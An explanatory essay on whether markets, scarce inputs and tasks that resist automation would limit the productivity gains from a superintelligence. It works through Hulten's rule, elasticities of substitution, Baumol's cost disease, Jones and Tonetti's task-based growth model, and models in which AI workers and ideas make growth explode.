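# Could Markets Limit How Much a Superintelligence Raises Productivity? Economic Theory and the History of Technology Diffusion

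## What the question asks, and the economics it needs

A superintelligence is an AI system, or a group of them, that far exceeds people at nearly all cognitive work. Economists and AI researchers disagree about how much one would raise productivity, meaning the output an economy gets from each hour of work. Some expect output to grow about as fast as one would expect from the system's abilities. Others expect markets, institutions and scarce inputs to limit the gains, perhaps for a long time. For example, even if a system designed a thousand promising drugs in a week, there would still have to be patients for the trials, factories to make the pills and somebody to pay for them.

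US production of AI appears to have grown very fast, while US labour productivity has grown at close to its long-run average rate. *Measuring the AI Economy* (Korinek and McKelvey, 2026) estimates that quality-adjusted US production of AI, counting both the running of models and their training, grew by more than 2,000 per cent a year in 2024 and 2025. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) first reported that output per hour in nonfarm businesses grew by 2.1 per cent in the year to the third quarter of 2026 (*Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*), then revised the figure to 2.4 per cent (*Productivity and Costs*, 2026). The average since 1947 is 2.2 per cent.

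The research group Epoch AI argues that AI would make growth very fast. In most growth models, firms can buy more machines at will, but the workforce grows only as fast as the population. AI workers run on chips, which factories can make more of. Once AI can do the work, extra output pays for more chips, which raise output again. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, the main lesson of the literature is that AI labour accumulates far more easily than human labour, and that this growing workforce drives very fast growth across a range of standard models.

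The economists Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, give the other answer. They think AI capabilities are already exploding, and that nothing in growth theory rules out double-digit growth. Their claim covers only the next 10 to 15 years, for which they find 4 to 5 per cent a year a more reasonable baseline. Growth above 10 per cent would require several conditions to hold at once. Automation would have to reach the whole economy quickly, and people would have to keep spending heavily on whatever is automated. The extra output would need buyers, and firms willing to invest to produce it. AI-driven cyberattacks would have to leave most of the gains intact, and AI would have to automate research itself. The question is therefore whether those conditions will hold within that period. Projections differ widely. A research summary by Princeton (2026) compares the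 10 to 20 per cent a year projected by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, with the economist Daron Acemoglu's 0.5 per cent in total over a decade.

### Productivity, levels and growth rates

Output per hour is labour productivity. Suppose a baker who makes 20 loaves an hour buys a second oven and now makes 30. Labour productivity has risen by half, but the oven cost money, and part of the rise is simply a return on it. Total factor productivity (TFP) measures output per combined unit of labour and capital, so it rises only when the baker gets more bread out of the same hours and the same ovens. The two are linked:

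growth of output per hour = growth of TFP + (capital's share of income × growth of capital per hour)

The gap between labour productivity and TFP growth can be large. In Anthropic's November 2025 note *Estimating productivity gains*, a rise of 1.8 percentage points a year in labour productivity corresponds to about 1.1 points of TFP. The remaining 0.7 points come from equipment that firms would buy because the technology made it worth having. A forecast of "productivity" that doesn't specify which measure it uses can therefore be off by more than a third for that reason alone.

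Forecasts also mix up two kinds of gain. A level effect is a one-time rise in output, after which growth returns to its old rate. A growth effect permanently raises the yearly growth rate. Cunningham (2025), who has compiled AI growth forecasts, describes one that contains both. It has a level effect of 18 per cent spread over ten years, because cognitive workers get more done, and a growth effect of 1 percentage point a year, because those workers include the people who invent things. The level effect contributes more at first, but the growth effect overtakes it after about 17 years, and after 50 years the growth effect alone has made the economy more than 60 per cent larger than it would otherwise have been.

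Compounding makes growth rates hard to judge by feel. Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the yearly rate. Becoming twice as rich in that time sounds like a great deal and requires growth of 4.7 per cent a year, while becoming ten times as rich requires 16.6 per cent. The table extends their arithmetic to other rates, including the 7 per cent that Harford (2025) uses in *If AI lifts off, will living standards follow?* to illustrate a doubling every decade.

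| Growth per year | Time to double | Output after 15 years | Output after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | 33 years | 1.4 times today's | 1.9 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times | 4 times |
| 7% | 10 years | 2.8 times | 7.6 times |
| 16.6% | 4.5 years | 10 times | 100 times |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times | 2,600 times |

The bottom row shows the usual threshold for "explosive growth", which is world output growing by about 30 per cent a year, roughly ten times the recent rate. *The limits to explosive growth*, from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), takes that definition from earlier work by Davidson and by Erdil and Besiroglu.

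After a slow start, growth must be faster to reach the same target on time. If growth stays at 2 per cent for the first five years, doubling by year 15, or 2041, takes about 6 per cent a year over the remaining ten. A tenfold rise takes almost 25 per cent a year, which would be extraordinary.

### Hulten's rule

According to the standard rule, which the economist Charles Hulten set out in 1978, a small efficiency gain in one activity raises the economy's total output by the gain times that activity's share of spending.

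Take an economy that spends 5 per cent of its income on bookkeeping, and software that cuts the cost of bookkeeping by 20 per cent. The gain is 0.20 × 0.05, or about 1 per cent of output. Out of every $100, bookkeeping used to absorb $5 and now absorbs $4, which leaves a dollar's worth of people and equipment free to make something else. Elliott and Jackson (2025), in *Supply Chain Disruptions, the Structure of Production Networks*, write the rule in a form that also covers losses:

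(% change in GDP) ÷ (% change in the activity's productivity) = spending on the activity ÷ GDP

Gross domestic product (GDP) is the standard measure of total output. The rule implies that even a large productivity gain in a small activity adds little to GDP. Software that did the bookkeeping for free would save at most $5 in every $100, unless people found a use for far more bookkeeping than they buy now. Steam power is a historical example. *A New Industrial Revolution?* (Kishtainy, 2025) cites the economic historian Nicholas Crafts, who found that steam's gains came only after 1830 because the sectors that first used it were a small part of the economy.

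The same rule can also produce larger estimates of AI's effect. The 18 per cent level effect in Cunningham's compendium comes from multiplying a 30 per cent average improvement for cognitive workers by their share of the wage bill, about 60 per cent. But the rule breaks down for very large changes, because they alter the spending shares on which the calculation rests. Elasticities determine which way those shares move.

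### Three elasticities, and fragility

An elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to a change in another. Economists use the word for at least three things that matter here.

The elasticity of substitution describes how easily more of one input, or one task, can make up for less of another. A cook who runs out of butter can often use oil, but a car maker that runs out of steering wheels cannot use extra engines instead. As Elliott and Jackson point out, it can build only as many cars as it has steering wheels. When the elasticity is below one, each input is essential, and the scarce one sets a ceiling on output however plentiful the other is. An essential task that improves slowly is a weak link. Much of the argument about superintelligence depends on whether unlimited cheap thinking can stand in for laboratory time, building work or nursing.

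The price elasticity of demand is the percentage rise in the quantity people buy when the price falls by 1 per cent. It is low for salt, because people eat little more of it when it gets cheaper, and higher for flights. If the elasticity is 0.3, a 10 per cent price cut raises the quantity sold by about 3 per cent, and total spending on the product *falls* by about 7 per cent. The product's weight in Hulten's rule therefore shrinks as the technology for making it improves. If the elasticity is above one, spending rises and the weight grows.

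The elasticity of supply is the percentage rise in the quantity supplied when the price rises by 1 per cent. Ice cream at a beach is in elastic supply because a van can double its sales by evening on a hot day, but the number of parking spaces is fixed, whatever drivers will pay, until somebody builds another car park. Supply is nearly always more elastic over ten years than over ten weeks, so a shortage that is severe at first may later disappear.

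Fragility, a separate concept, is how far damage to one part of an economy spreads to the rest. During a power cut, a shop loses far more than the price of the electricity it didn't use, because the tills, lights and freezers all stop. Elliott and Jackson quote the economist Larry Summers on a hypothetical group of economists who reason that because electricity is only 4 per cent of the economy, losing 80 per cent of it could not reduce output by more than 3 per cent. Their reasoning is roughly sound in the long run, but it greatly underestimates the loss in the week of the blackout.

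Elliott and Jackson calculate the difference for integrated circuits, a market worth about $500 billion. If chip production becomes 5 per cent less productive and everyone has time to adjust, chips cost about 5 per cent more and the loss is around $25 billion, as Hulten's rule predicts. In the short run, a 5 per cent shortage stops production of 5 per cent of the final goods that contain chips. Final goods containing chips are worth about $5 trillion in total, so the loss is around $250 billion, ten times as much. The calculation assumes that customers cannot switch suppliers and that price changes do not redirect scarce chips to their best uses, so it is a benchmark for the very short run. It would apply equally to AI services once many products required them.

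### Capability, use and output

Economists often class AI with steam and electricity as a general-purpose technology, one that most industries use, that keeps improving and that prompts further inventions. Cave, Waterson and Battisti (2023), in *Economic Impact of Significant New Deployment of Infrastructure*, trace the term to Bresnahan and Trajtenberg, who in 1995 stressed that such a technology has a wide range of uses and gives its users opportunities to invent, which they called innovation complementarity. Later definitions add that the technology works together with other inputs. These include skills, buildings, power, data and new routines, and without them the technology may do very little. This is why such technologies can have modest effects for years and enormous ones eventually. Kishtainy regards AI as a new "method of invention" as well as a labour-saving tool, and if so, a level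 effect might turn into a growth effect.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users, together with how intensively they use it. The time between an invention and its use in a given place or industry is the adoption lag. Both stand between what a system can do and what it adds to output, and a rough formula in the spirit of Hulten's rule keeps the pieces apart:

gain in output ≈ (share of spending on work the system can do) × (fraction of that work for which people use it) × (cost saving where they use it)

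Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model can do work that accounts for 40 per cent of spending, people use it for a tenth of that work, and it cuts costs there by a quarter. Multiplying these gives a 1 per cent rise in output. If a better model could do 60 per cent of the work, with the other terms unchanged, the gain would be 1.5 per cent. If people instead used the original model for half the work it can do, the gain would be 5 per cent. The terms do affect each other, because a better model saves more wherever people use it and gives hesitant people a reason to start.

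Anthropic's estimate fixes two of these terms by assumption. Its researchers had the company's model, Claude, judge how long the tasks in 100,000 real conversations would have taken without AI, and Claude put the average time saving at about 80 per cent. They weighted each task by its share of the national wage bill and counted no gain for tasks that did not appear in the conversations. The result, the 1.8 points a year over ten years already mentioned, assumes that every workplace adopts AI within the decade and that the models never improve on those of 2025. Those assumptions err in opposite directions, and Anthropic does not offer the number as a prediction. The estimate also omits the time people spend checking the model's work after the conversation ends, which probably makes the savings look larger than they are.

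Actual use of AI falls far short of universal adoption. In the survey of 6,000 executives by Nick Bloom and coauthors that Princeton summarises, about 70 per cent of firms use AI. About three-quarters of the executives use it themselves, for an average of 1.5 hours a week, which is under 4 per cent of a 40-hour week. They report little effect on productivity over the past three years. Such light use also explains why large gains in single tasks can coexist with flat national productivity figures. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, divides the evidence into "micro" and "macro" for this reason, and finds the gains mostly in the micro studies.

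### What GDP leaves out

GDP counts the market value of the final goods and services a country produces. It leaves out unpaid work at home, leisure and most of the benefit people get from free goods and services. A patient who gets a sound answer from a free chatbot and cancels a $150 appointment lowers GDP by $150 but may be better off. Spending to clean up after a cyberattack can raise GDP, even though it only restores what people had before. Moll and Imas accept that GDP may miss part of AI's effect on welfare, so low GDP growth is weaker evidence about living standards than about market output. National accounts also spread AI activity across many industry categories, so Korinek and McKelvey propose a separate "AI GDP" to track it as a whole.

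The way statisticians add up output creates a stranger problem. Real GDP growth is, roughly, an average of the growth rates of different goods, weighted by what people spend on each. Suppose people spend half their income on recorded music and half on haircuts. If the quantity of music doubles and the number of haircuts stays the same, GDP grows by about 50 per cent. Now suppose people have all the music they want and spend only 2 per cent of their income on it. If music doubles again, GDP grows by only 2 per cent, even though the technology has improved just as fast. *The ambiguous effect of full automation + new goods on GDP growth* extends this to an economy where machines do all the work and new products keep appearing, and argues that GDP has no necessary connection with technological capacity in the everyday sense. Its author thinks the point is real and underappreciated, but not a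 very strong reason to expect slow growth after full automation.

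## Growth theory: how tasks that resist automation limit total output

Charles Jones, a growth economist at Stanford, thinks AI will probably be the most transformative technology of the modern era, but he expects its effect on growth to come slowly. Production takes many different tasks, and the tasks machines can't yet do limit the value of the ones they can. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), Jones points out that a desktop computer gives its owner about 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, but doesn't make the owner 100 million times more productive. The computer can invert a matrix almost instantly, but somebody still has to decide which matrix to invert.

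*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) puts this idea into a growth model that treats AI as the latest stage of more than 200 years of automation. In the model, bottlenecks can hold growth down, but growth can also explode if AI automates the production of both goods and ideas. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) fits a model of this kind to US data. Its estimates changed with each version, so it matters which one a critic is quoting. Version 0.4, dated 29 March 2026, has the estimates of past growth, and Jones's slides of 1 May have later simulations.

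### Output as a combination of tasks

Suppose an economy has a fixed list of tasks, such as ploughing, welding, bookkeeping and nursing. Write Y for total output, Y₁ for the quantity of task 1, Y₂ for the quantity of task 2, and so on. Economists usually combine them with a function that has a constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

Y = (α₁Y₁^((σ−1)/σ) + α₂Y₂^((σ−1)/σ) + …)^(σ/(σ−1))

The α's are weights for the importance of each task. The Greek letter σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and "constant" means that it stays the same whether a task is scarce or abundant. When σ is 0.5, the inner and outer powers all become −1:

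Y = 1 ÷ (α₁/Y₁ + α₂/Y₂ + …)

A commuter who drives 30 kilometres on a motorway and 30 on back roads, all at 60 kilometres an hour, takes an hour. If the motorway half took no time, the trip would still take half an hour, so the average speed could never exceed 120 kilometres an hour. The same arithmetic can apply to an economy with two equally important tasks, each starting at a quantity of 1. If the quantity of one task rises to 10 while the other stays at 1, output rises from 1 to 1.82. If it rises to 100, output reaches 1.98, and even an infinite quantity would only bring output to 2.

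The same happens for any σ below one. The power (σ−1)/σ is then negative, so a task's term shrinks towards zero as its quantity grows, and the remaining terms keep output finite. If σ is one or more, making a single task infinitely productive makes output infinite. Jones and Tonetti regard that as a good reason to assume σ is below one, since it is hard to believe that unlimited bookkeeping could make a country infinitely rich.

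Michael Kremer's "O-ring" model of 1993 is an earlier version of the weak-link idea. Its name comes from the rubber seals that failed in the cold and destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, a story that Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) retells from Jones's essay. In Kremer's model the chances of success at each step multiply. A product with 20 steps that each succeed 99 per cent of the time works 82 per cent of the time. If one of the 20 steps succeeds only half the time, the product works 41 per cent of the time, however good the other 19 are. (Weak links also make damage to a single step costly, which is a question of fragility.)

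The CES model also needs a rule for who does each task. In Jones and Tonetti's version, machines and people are perfect substitutes within a task:

quantity of a task = (machine productivity × machines) + (worker productivity × workers)

Firms use a worker or a robot for a task, depending on which is cheaper. A robot that costs $20 an hour and packs 40 boxes an hour costs 50 cents a box. A worker who earns $24 an hour and packs 60 costs 40 cents a box, so the firm keeps the worker. It will automate the task once the robot improves enough, or wages rise enough, to make the robot cheaper per box. Firms can therefore switch easily between workers and robots, but they can hardly do without packing.

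### Baumol's cost disease and the income of computers

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described what happens to work that machines don't make more productive. Suppose factories become more productive every year and hairdressers don't. Factory wages rise, and salons have to raise their own pay to keep staff, so haircuts become more expensive relative to factory goods. If people still want haircuts, they spend a growing share of their money on them. The economy then grows more slowly, because more of it consists of work that hardly improves. Jones (2025) describes growth as limited by what is essential but hard to improve, rather than by what people do well.

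In the two-task economy, each task initially accounts for half of all spending. The improved task's share falls to 9 per cent after the tenfold improvement and to 1 per cent after the hundredfold improvement. By Hulten's rule, further progress in that task then adds almost nothing to total output.

Computers are the main real-world example. Jones and Tonetti report that the share of US business income going to computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 per cent during the late-1990s dot-com boom, then fell to 3.0 per cent. The use of computing power grew enormously, but its price fell faster, as one would expect if σ is below one.

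This is decent evidence, though the share falls as computing gets cheaper and rises as firms give computers new tasks. The effect of new tasks was evidently larger in the late 1990s. The figures come from a December 2024 BLS release, so they miss most of the surge in AI production that Korinek and McKelvey measured. If the share has since risen well above its old peak, that would suggest firms are giving computers new work faster than the old work is getting cheaper.

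### What free software would be worth

Jones and Tonetti derive a short formula for the gain from making a whole group of tasks free. Divide the economy into group A, which machines will do in unlimited quantities, and group R, which is everything else. Let s be the share of spending that goes to group A today, and write p for the power (σ−1)/σ, which is negative. The CES function becomes

Y^p = α_A × Y_A^p + α_R × Y_R^p

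As Y_A becomes infinite, its term falls to zero, and only the second term is left to determine the new level of output. In competitive markets, a group's share of spending equals its share of this sum, so the second term was originally a fraction 1 − s of the total. Therefore

(new Y ÷ old Y)^p = 1 − s

and taking the root gives

gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2 per cent of US GDP. If every task that software now performs became free and unlimited, output would be 1.007 times as large with σ at 0.25, 1.02 times with σ at 0.5, and 1.06 times with σ at 0.75. Cognitive work accounts for a much larger share. Labour earns about two-thirds of GDP, and Jones and Tonetti suppose that half of this pays for work that a remote worker could do at a computer, which makes s one-third. If all of that work became free and unlimited, output would be 1.14 times as large with σ at 0.25, 1.5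 times with σ at 0.5, and 3.38 times with σ at 0.75.

At their preferred σ of 0.3, a superintelligence that did all cognitive work, without limit and at no cost, would make the economy 19 per cent larger. Conversable Economist also quotes a 19 per cent gain from Jones's published essay, but there AI replaces half of all inputs instead of a third. The formula gives that result if σ is 0.2, so the lower elasticity happens to offset the larger share of automated work.

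### When the freed workers move

The 19 per cent figure is calculated with everything else held constant, including the quantity of the remaining tasks, so everybody who used to do cognitive work produces nothing afterwards. That seems too pessimistic for the long run.

Jones and Tonetti do not publish the version in which these people find other work, but it follows from their model in a few lines. Take an economy that uses only labour, with identical tasks, and let machines do a fraction s of them for free. The same workers now share out 1 − s of the tasks, so each remaining task gets 1/(1 − s) times as much labour as before. This multiplies the original gain:

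gain = (1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ)) × 1/(1 − s) = (1/(1 − s))^(1/(1−σ))

With a third of tasks automated and σ at 0.3, output rises by a factor of 1.78 instead of 1.19. The same exponent appears in Jones and Tonetti's expression for how automation raises labour productivity, so the larger gain is consistent with their model, though they leave it out of this example.

A real economy also has buildings and machines, which cannot switch tasks as people can. Suppose that capital-intensive tasks, cognitive work and other human work each take a third of spending, and that the freed workers double the labour available for other human work. The table extends the formula to this case. Only its first row is Jones and Tonetti's calculation.

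| What adjusts after cognitive work becomes free | Gain at σ = 0.3 | Gain at σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1.19 times | 1.5 times |
| Workers move, capital stays fixed | 1.48 times | 2 times |
| Workers move, and capital grows in step with output | 2.69 times | 4 times |

Spread over 15 years, a gain of 1.19 times adds about 1.2 percentage points a year to growth, and 2.69 times adds nearly 7. Most of the difference between a modest forecast and a dramatic one can therefore come from how people and investors respond to the automation, even with the same σ and the same technology. The last row is an upper estimate for that σ because it depends on every accountant becoming as good an electrician or nurse as the people already doing those jobs. Retraining alone could take much of the 15 years.

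Some of the movement happens inside a job, which makes it easier. Gans, in *The Last Ten Per Cent*, discusses Amodei's remark that if AI does 90 per cent of a job, everyone will do the other 10 per cent. A lawyer who no longer reviews routine documents can spend the time on the client's aims and on testing a strategy. Gans and Goldfarb (2026), in *O-Ring Automation*, find that workers' income can rise under partial automation because the bottleneck tasks become more valuable. Jones's slides give the example of radiology. The AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists, but there are more of them today and they earn more, because they do more than read scans.

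Moving workers matters even more when more tasks are automated. Jones and Tonetti consider an economy in which machines can do unlimited amounts of 95 per cent of tasks, and people must always do the other 5 per cent. At a σ of 0.3, their formula gives an economy 3.6 times as large. In the labour-only version, where the whole workforce moves to the remaining 5 per cent, the economy is about 72 times as large. Permanent weak links limit output, but the limit can be so high that it would hardly matter for decades.

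### Where US growth has come from since 1950

Jones and Tonetti also use the model to work out how much past growth came from automation, and in one sense their answer is none. A firm replaces a worker when a machine becomes equally cheap, so on the day of the switch it saves nothing. It benefits afterwards, because machines keep improving and people hardly do. If the machine's productivity grows 3.6 percentage points a year faster than the worker's, it will do the task for about half the worker's cost per unit after 20 years, at unchanged wages and rental prices. In the accounting this becomes

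TFP growth = (improvement in people + other sources) + capital's share of income × (improvement in machines − improvement in people)

TFP in US private business grew by 1.2 per cent a year from 1950 to 2023, and capital's share averaged 0.35. Jones and Tonetti also needed to know how quickly tasks passed from people to machines, which no statistical office records. They used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks for each sector and estimate how far machines had taken over each task by various dates.

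By these estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in private business in 1950 and 81 per cent in 2023. Each year, machines took over about 1.7 per cent of the tasks people still did. Concentrating workers on fewer tasks would by itself have raised their measured productivity by 1.7 ÷ (1 − 0.3), or 2.4 per cent a year, but it rose by 2.3 per cent. That leaves at most −0.1 per cent a year for improvements in people's ability at a given task and all other sources of TFP. The growth must therefore have come from better machines, which must have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people.

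The official data had already removed the effect of better education, which helps explain the low figure for people. Without a computer, a graduate today would probably not be much better than one from 1950 at writing an essay or inverting a matrix, to use Jones and Tonetti's examples.

They then imagine that machines had kept improving after 1950 but had taken over no new tasks. At least 87 per cent of TFP growth in private business would have disappeared. Machines would have become much better at the tasks they already performed, but spending would have shifted to the other tasks, as Baumol's argument predicts. Agriculture would have lost 28 per cent of its TFP growth. In four industries with data from 1987, the loss would have been 57 per cent in motor vehicles, 50 per cent in both retail and software, and 20 per cent in computers.

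The result depends a lot on the inputs. With σ at 0.1, the loss in private business falls from 87 to 57 per cent of TFP growth, which is still large. With σ at 0.5, it rises to 134 per cent, so productivity would have fallen without new automation. A σ of 0.5 also implies that people and other sources became less productive by at least 0.9 per cent a year for seven decades. That is hard to believe, so either σ is lower than 0.5 or ChatGPT's automation rate is too high.

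A lower automation rate would weaken the argument more. When Jones and Tonetti halve it, the minimum lead of machines over people in private business falls from 3.6 percentage points to 0.1, and in software it becomes negative. They give no figure for the lost growth in that case. A language model asked what share of a task machines did in 1957 could plausibly be off by a factor of two. In their January version, Jones and Tonetti called the ChatGPT estimates the key "weak link" in their results and planned to improve them. It is therefore plausible that automation has produced most of US productivity growth, but its contribution is still poorly measured.

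### Two simulations of the future

The simulations add a feedback loop in which output funds research and research improves the machines. Jones and Tonetti run them from 2020 with two sets of assumptions. In one, machines keep improving 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people, as they have across the private sector since 1950. In the other, machines everywhere improve 9.5 points a year faster than people, as they have in the computer industry. Jones calls the second scenario "Moore's Law Everywhere", after the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

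The results changed during the year:

| | Jones and Tonetti, January | Jones and Tonetti, March | Jones, slides of 1 May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past pace: income above trend in 2040 | 4% | 3% | 4% |
| Past pace: income above trend in 2060 | 19% | 13% | 15% |
| Computer pace: growth in 2030 | not simulated | 6.1% | 7.3% |
| Computer pace: growth in 2040 | not simulated | 9.6% | 13.0% |

In the May slides, growth rises from 2.0 per cent a year to only 2.6 per cent by 2060 if automation continues at its past pace. In the March paper, it makes almost no difference for 75 years whether machines can eventually do every task or people must do 3 per cent of them forever, because the economy is still far from automating the last tasks.

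The projections are very different if machines improve at the computer industry's pace. In the May slides, income is 3.2 times its old trend by 2040 and 23.5 times by 2050. In the March version, it becomes infinite before 2060 unless some essential tasks always need people. Infinite income is impossible, so this result means only that growth in the model accelerates past any fixed rate. This simulation starts at 4.7 per cent growth in 2020, which the US economy has not come close to sustaining, so "2040" means 20 years after machines everywhere begin to improve at the computer industry's pace.

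Jones and Tonetti think the truth probably lies between the two cases. The cases differ so widely that the assumed pace matters far more than anything else in the simulations. Neither set of assumptions comes from data about AI. The industry figures end in 2017 and the private-sector figures in 2023.

Even the slow simulation is close to the threshold for explosive growth. Φ (phi) determines the strength of the feedback loop. Growth eventually settles at a steady rate if Φ is below one, and accelerates without limit if it is above one. Φ is 2.06 at the computer pace and 0.95 at the past pace. A value of 0.95 implies that growth would eventually reach 19 per cent a year, although the economy would take a very long time to get there. The 15 per cent gain by 2060 in the same simulation therefore doesn't show that AI can't transform growth.

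### How well economists know the elasticity

The results depend heavily on σ, but there is little direct evidence for its value. Economists mostly take it from studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers in general. Jones and Tonetti cite a review by Gechert and coauthors that argues for an average of 0.3, work by Young that finds 0.4 to 0.5, and work by Oberfield and Raval that finds 0.5 to 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat these figures as upper limits because firms hand more tasks to machines when wages rise, so capital and labour substitute for each other more easily overall than the tasks do. This reasoning is sound within their model, but it makes the estimate of σ depend on the model being right.

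Other researchers choose higher values. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), models of AI-driven growth use an elasticity between tasks of 0.5 to 0.67, and these values also come from estimates for capital and labour. The same paper uses 0.61 for its central case, with a range from 0 to 0.83. In the formula for free cognitive work, before any workers move, that range gives results from no gain to an economy about seven times as large. Raising the elasticity from 0.3 to 0.67 increases the gain from 19 per cent to 125 per cent.

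Studies of capital and labour also estimate σ from fairly ordinary price changes, such as wages rising by a tenth relative to the cost of machines. The formula applies that estimate to a price that falls to zero. A CES function assumes that σ stays constant however far the price falls, but there is little evidence on whether this is true for such large changes. If thinking were free and unlimited, firms might redesign their work in ways that no past wage rise made worthwhile. They might also run out of uses for more thinking sooner than a constant elasticity implies.

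The elasticity between tasks is probably also higher over 30 years than over three, just as people can adapt to a loss of electricity far better over years than within a week. The model uses the same value for both periods. The strongest evidence for a low σ over long periods is that computers' share of income has fallen since 2000, although firms have had more than two decades to find new uses for cheap computing. This evidence covers only one technology, which could not reason about how people should use it.

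### Can people get round the weak links?

A weak link limits output only while people need it. They might automate it, help workers do it faster, or find a product that doesn't require it. Nearly every business once depended on carrying letters, for example, but email made most of that work unnecessary.

Jones and Tonetti can fit email into their model by defining the task broadly, as "get the message to the customer", and treating email as a new procedure for doing it. They have to handle new methods this way because adding a task would often *reduce* output in their model, since it is one more thing that has to go right. They also tried a version in which new goods can bring new tasks, and report that it makes many of the same predictions. But the choice of definition affects how severe the weak links appear, because "carry the letter" is much harder to replace than "send the message".

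Their data on past automation cannot settle this. For at least one industry, motor vehicles, they asked ChatGPT to list only tasks that were part of production both in 1950 and today, including those that machines have since taken over completely. This excludes tasks that firms stopped needing in between, so the method can record machines taking over a weak link but not people finding a way to do without it.

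Responding to the January version and its 4 per cent gain by 2040, Dominic Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that nothing in the model is specific to AI. In the model, a single stock of ideas improves machines at all tasks in a fixed pattern. In practice, companies would aim their research at the bottlenecks, where the profits are highest. Jones's own slides support this, since they describe weak links as the source of scarcity and therefore of high returns. But companies have long had this incentive. Nursing and building work have been expensive for a long time, and the slow historical rate of automation already reflects attempts to reduce those costs. Coey's objection is strongest if AI makes directed research much more productive than it used to be.

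Coey also questions whether AI will leave the research process unchanged. Jones and Tonetti use a parameter from earlier work, φ, to describe how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and set it at −2. If AI made it easier to retrieve and recombine old ideas, φ would be higher. Coey doesn't calculate the effect, but raising φ from −2 to −1, with everything else unchanged, increases Φ in the slow simulation from 0.95 to about 1.4, and growth eventually explodes instead of settling down. He adds that the model has no separate loop in which AI improves AI.

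Coey would also add "digital workers" to the model as a third kind of input, which investment can multiply as it multiplies machines. Jones and Tonetti already let machines replace people perfectly at any task the machines can do, and a digital worker is a machine in that sense, so the addition changes less than it seems to. The difference is that digital workers could take over hundreds of tasks at once, while machines have historically taken them over a few at a time. Finally, he points out that people and machines often do a task together. If advice from an AI system lets a nurse safely look after a third more patients, the weak link gets stronger although no machine has replaced her, and the model does not allow for that. Coey concedes that suggesting such changes is much easier than building a model with them.

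In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), Farboodi, Koh and Xia model machines that improve through data. They find that full automation is the eventual outcome even with σ below one, as long as the returns to data don't diminish too quickly. Machines then get better at the next task fast enough to keep taking over work from people, and in the limit production depends entirely on capital. Because the result describes what happens after unlimited time, it is a counterexample to the claim that some human weak links must be permanent, but it is little guide to the next 15 years.

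The blogger Bayesian Investor disputes the timing, and expects robots that can do general physical work as well as a typical person by about the end of this decade and growth of at least 30 per cent a year by 2040. The blogger accepts Jones's model and thinks it would produce roughly that growth forecast under these assumptions. On this view, σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour. Jones and Tonetti's examples of work that may need people for decades include calming a patient with dementia at night, rewiring a renovated building and running a kindergarten class. The blogger predicts that by about 2030 machines will outperform people at whichever of these tasks growth requires.

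In the model, when labour's share of income is stable, output per worker grows at roughly the automation rate divided by 1 − σ, plus any improvement in people's own productivity. With σ at 0.3, the historical automation rate of 1.7 per cent a year gives growth of about 2.4 per cent. For growth to reach 30 per cent, machines would have to take over about a fifth of all remaining human tasks every year. Raising σ to 0.5 would lower that share only to about 15 per cent, so the blogger is right to concentrate on the automation rate.

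The blog's main evidence is the rapid rise in the length of tasks that AI can complete, measured by the research organisation METR. According to the latest figures, in *Efficiency vs Capability*, the task length at which the best models succeed half the time doubled every 196 days from 2019 to 2025, and has doubled every 131 days since 2023. METR's tests are mostly software work, however, and the blogger is conjecturing that the trend extends to physical work. In support, the blog cites two research systems for robot dexterity and describes the remaining problems as fairly ordinary hardware engineering. If that is correct, the weak links after 2030 will mostly be things like energy.

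## Growth theory: the case that broad automation would make growth explode

A bakery that buys a second oven usually needs a second baker. For much the same reason, buying machines has never made an economy grow quickly for long. Each new machine has fewer people to run it than the last, so it adds less. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. An AI system that could do the baker's job would change this, because the bakery could then use its profits to buy AI bakers as well as ovens. In the extreme case, machines can replicate themselves, as Trammell and Korinek (2023) put it in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*.

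### When investment can produce workers

A common way to write output is

Y = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7

K is the stock of machines and buildings, L is the number of workers and A is the level of technology. Doubling both K and L doubles output, but doubling K alone raises it by only 23 per cent. Investment can't produce people, so K grows faster than L, and growth slows to the rate that population growth and technological progress can sustain. If AI workers can replace people, L can grow as fast as K. An economy that reinvests a steady share of its output then grows at a steady rate, even if its technology never improves.

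Growth speeds up if the extra workers also have ideas. Any number of bakeries can use the same recipe at once, but not the same oven, so a new idea raises the output of every worker and machine already in place. Ideas get harder to find, however. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, use an estimate for the US economy by Nicholas Bloom and coauthors, which implies that doubling research effort eventually raises the level of technology by about 25 per cent (a power of 0.32). Doubling the machines, the workers and the research therefore multiplies output by 2 × 1.25, or 2.5. Because the larger economy is also more productive, it reaches its next doubling sooner.

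The table shows a hypothetical example. In each row, the stock that investment can produce initially grows by 10 per cent a year, nothing wears out and the human population is constant.

| What investment can produce | Growth of output at the start | Output after 10 years | After 20 years | After 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machines only | 3% | 1.3 times | 1.5 times | 1.5 times |
| Machines and AI workers | 10% | 2.7 times | 7.4 times | 12 times |
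| Machines, AI workers and ideas | 13% | 4.9 times | 68 times | 760 times |

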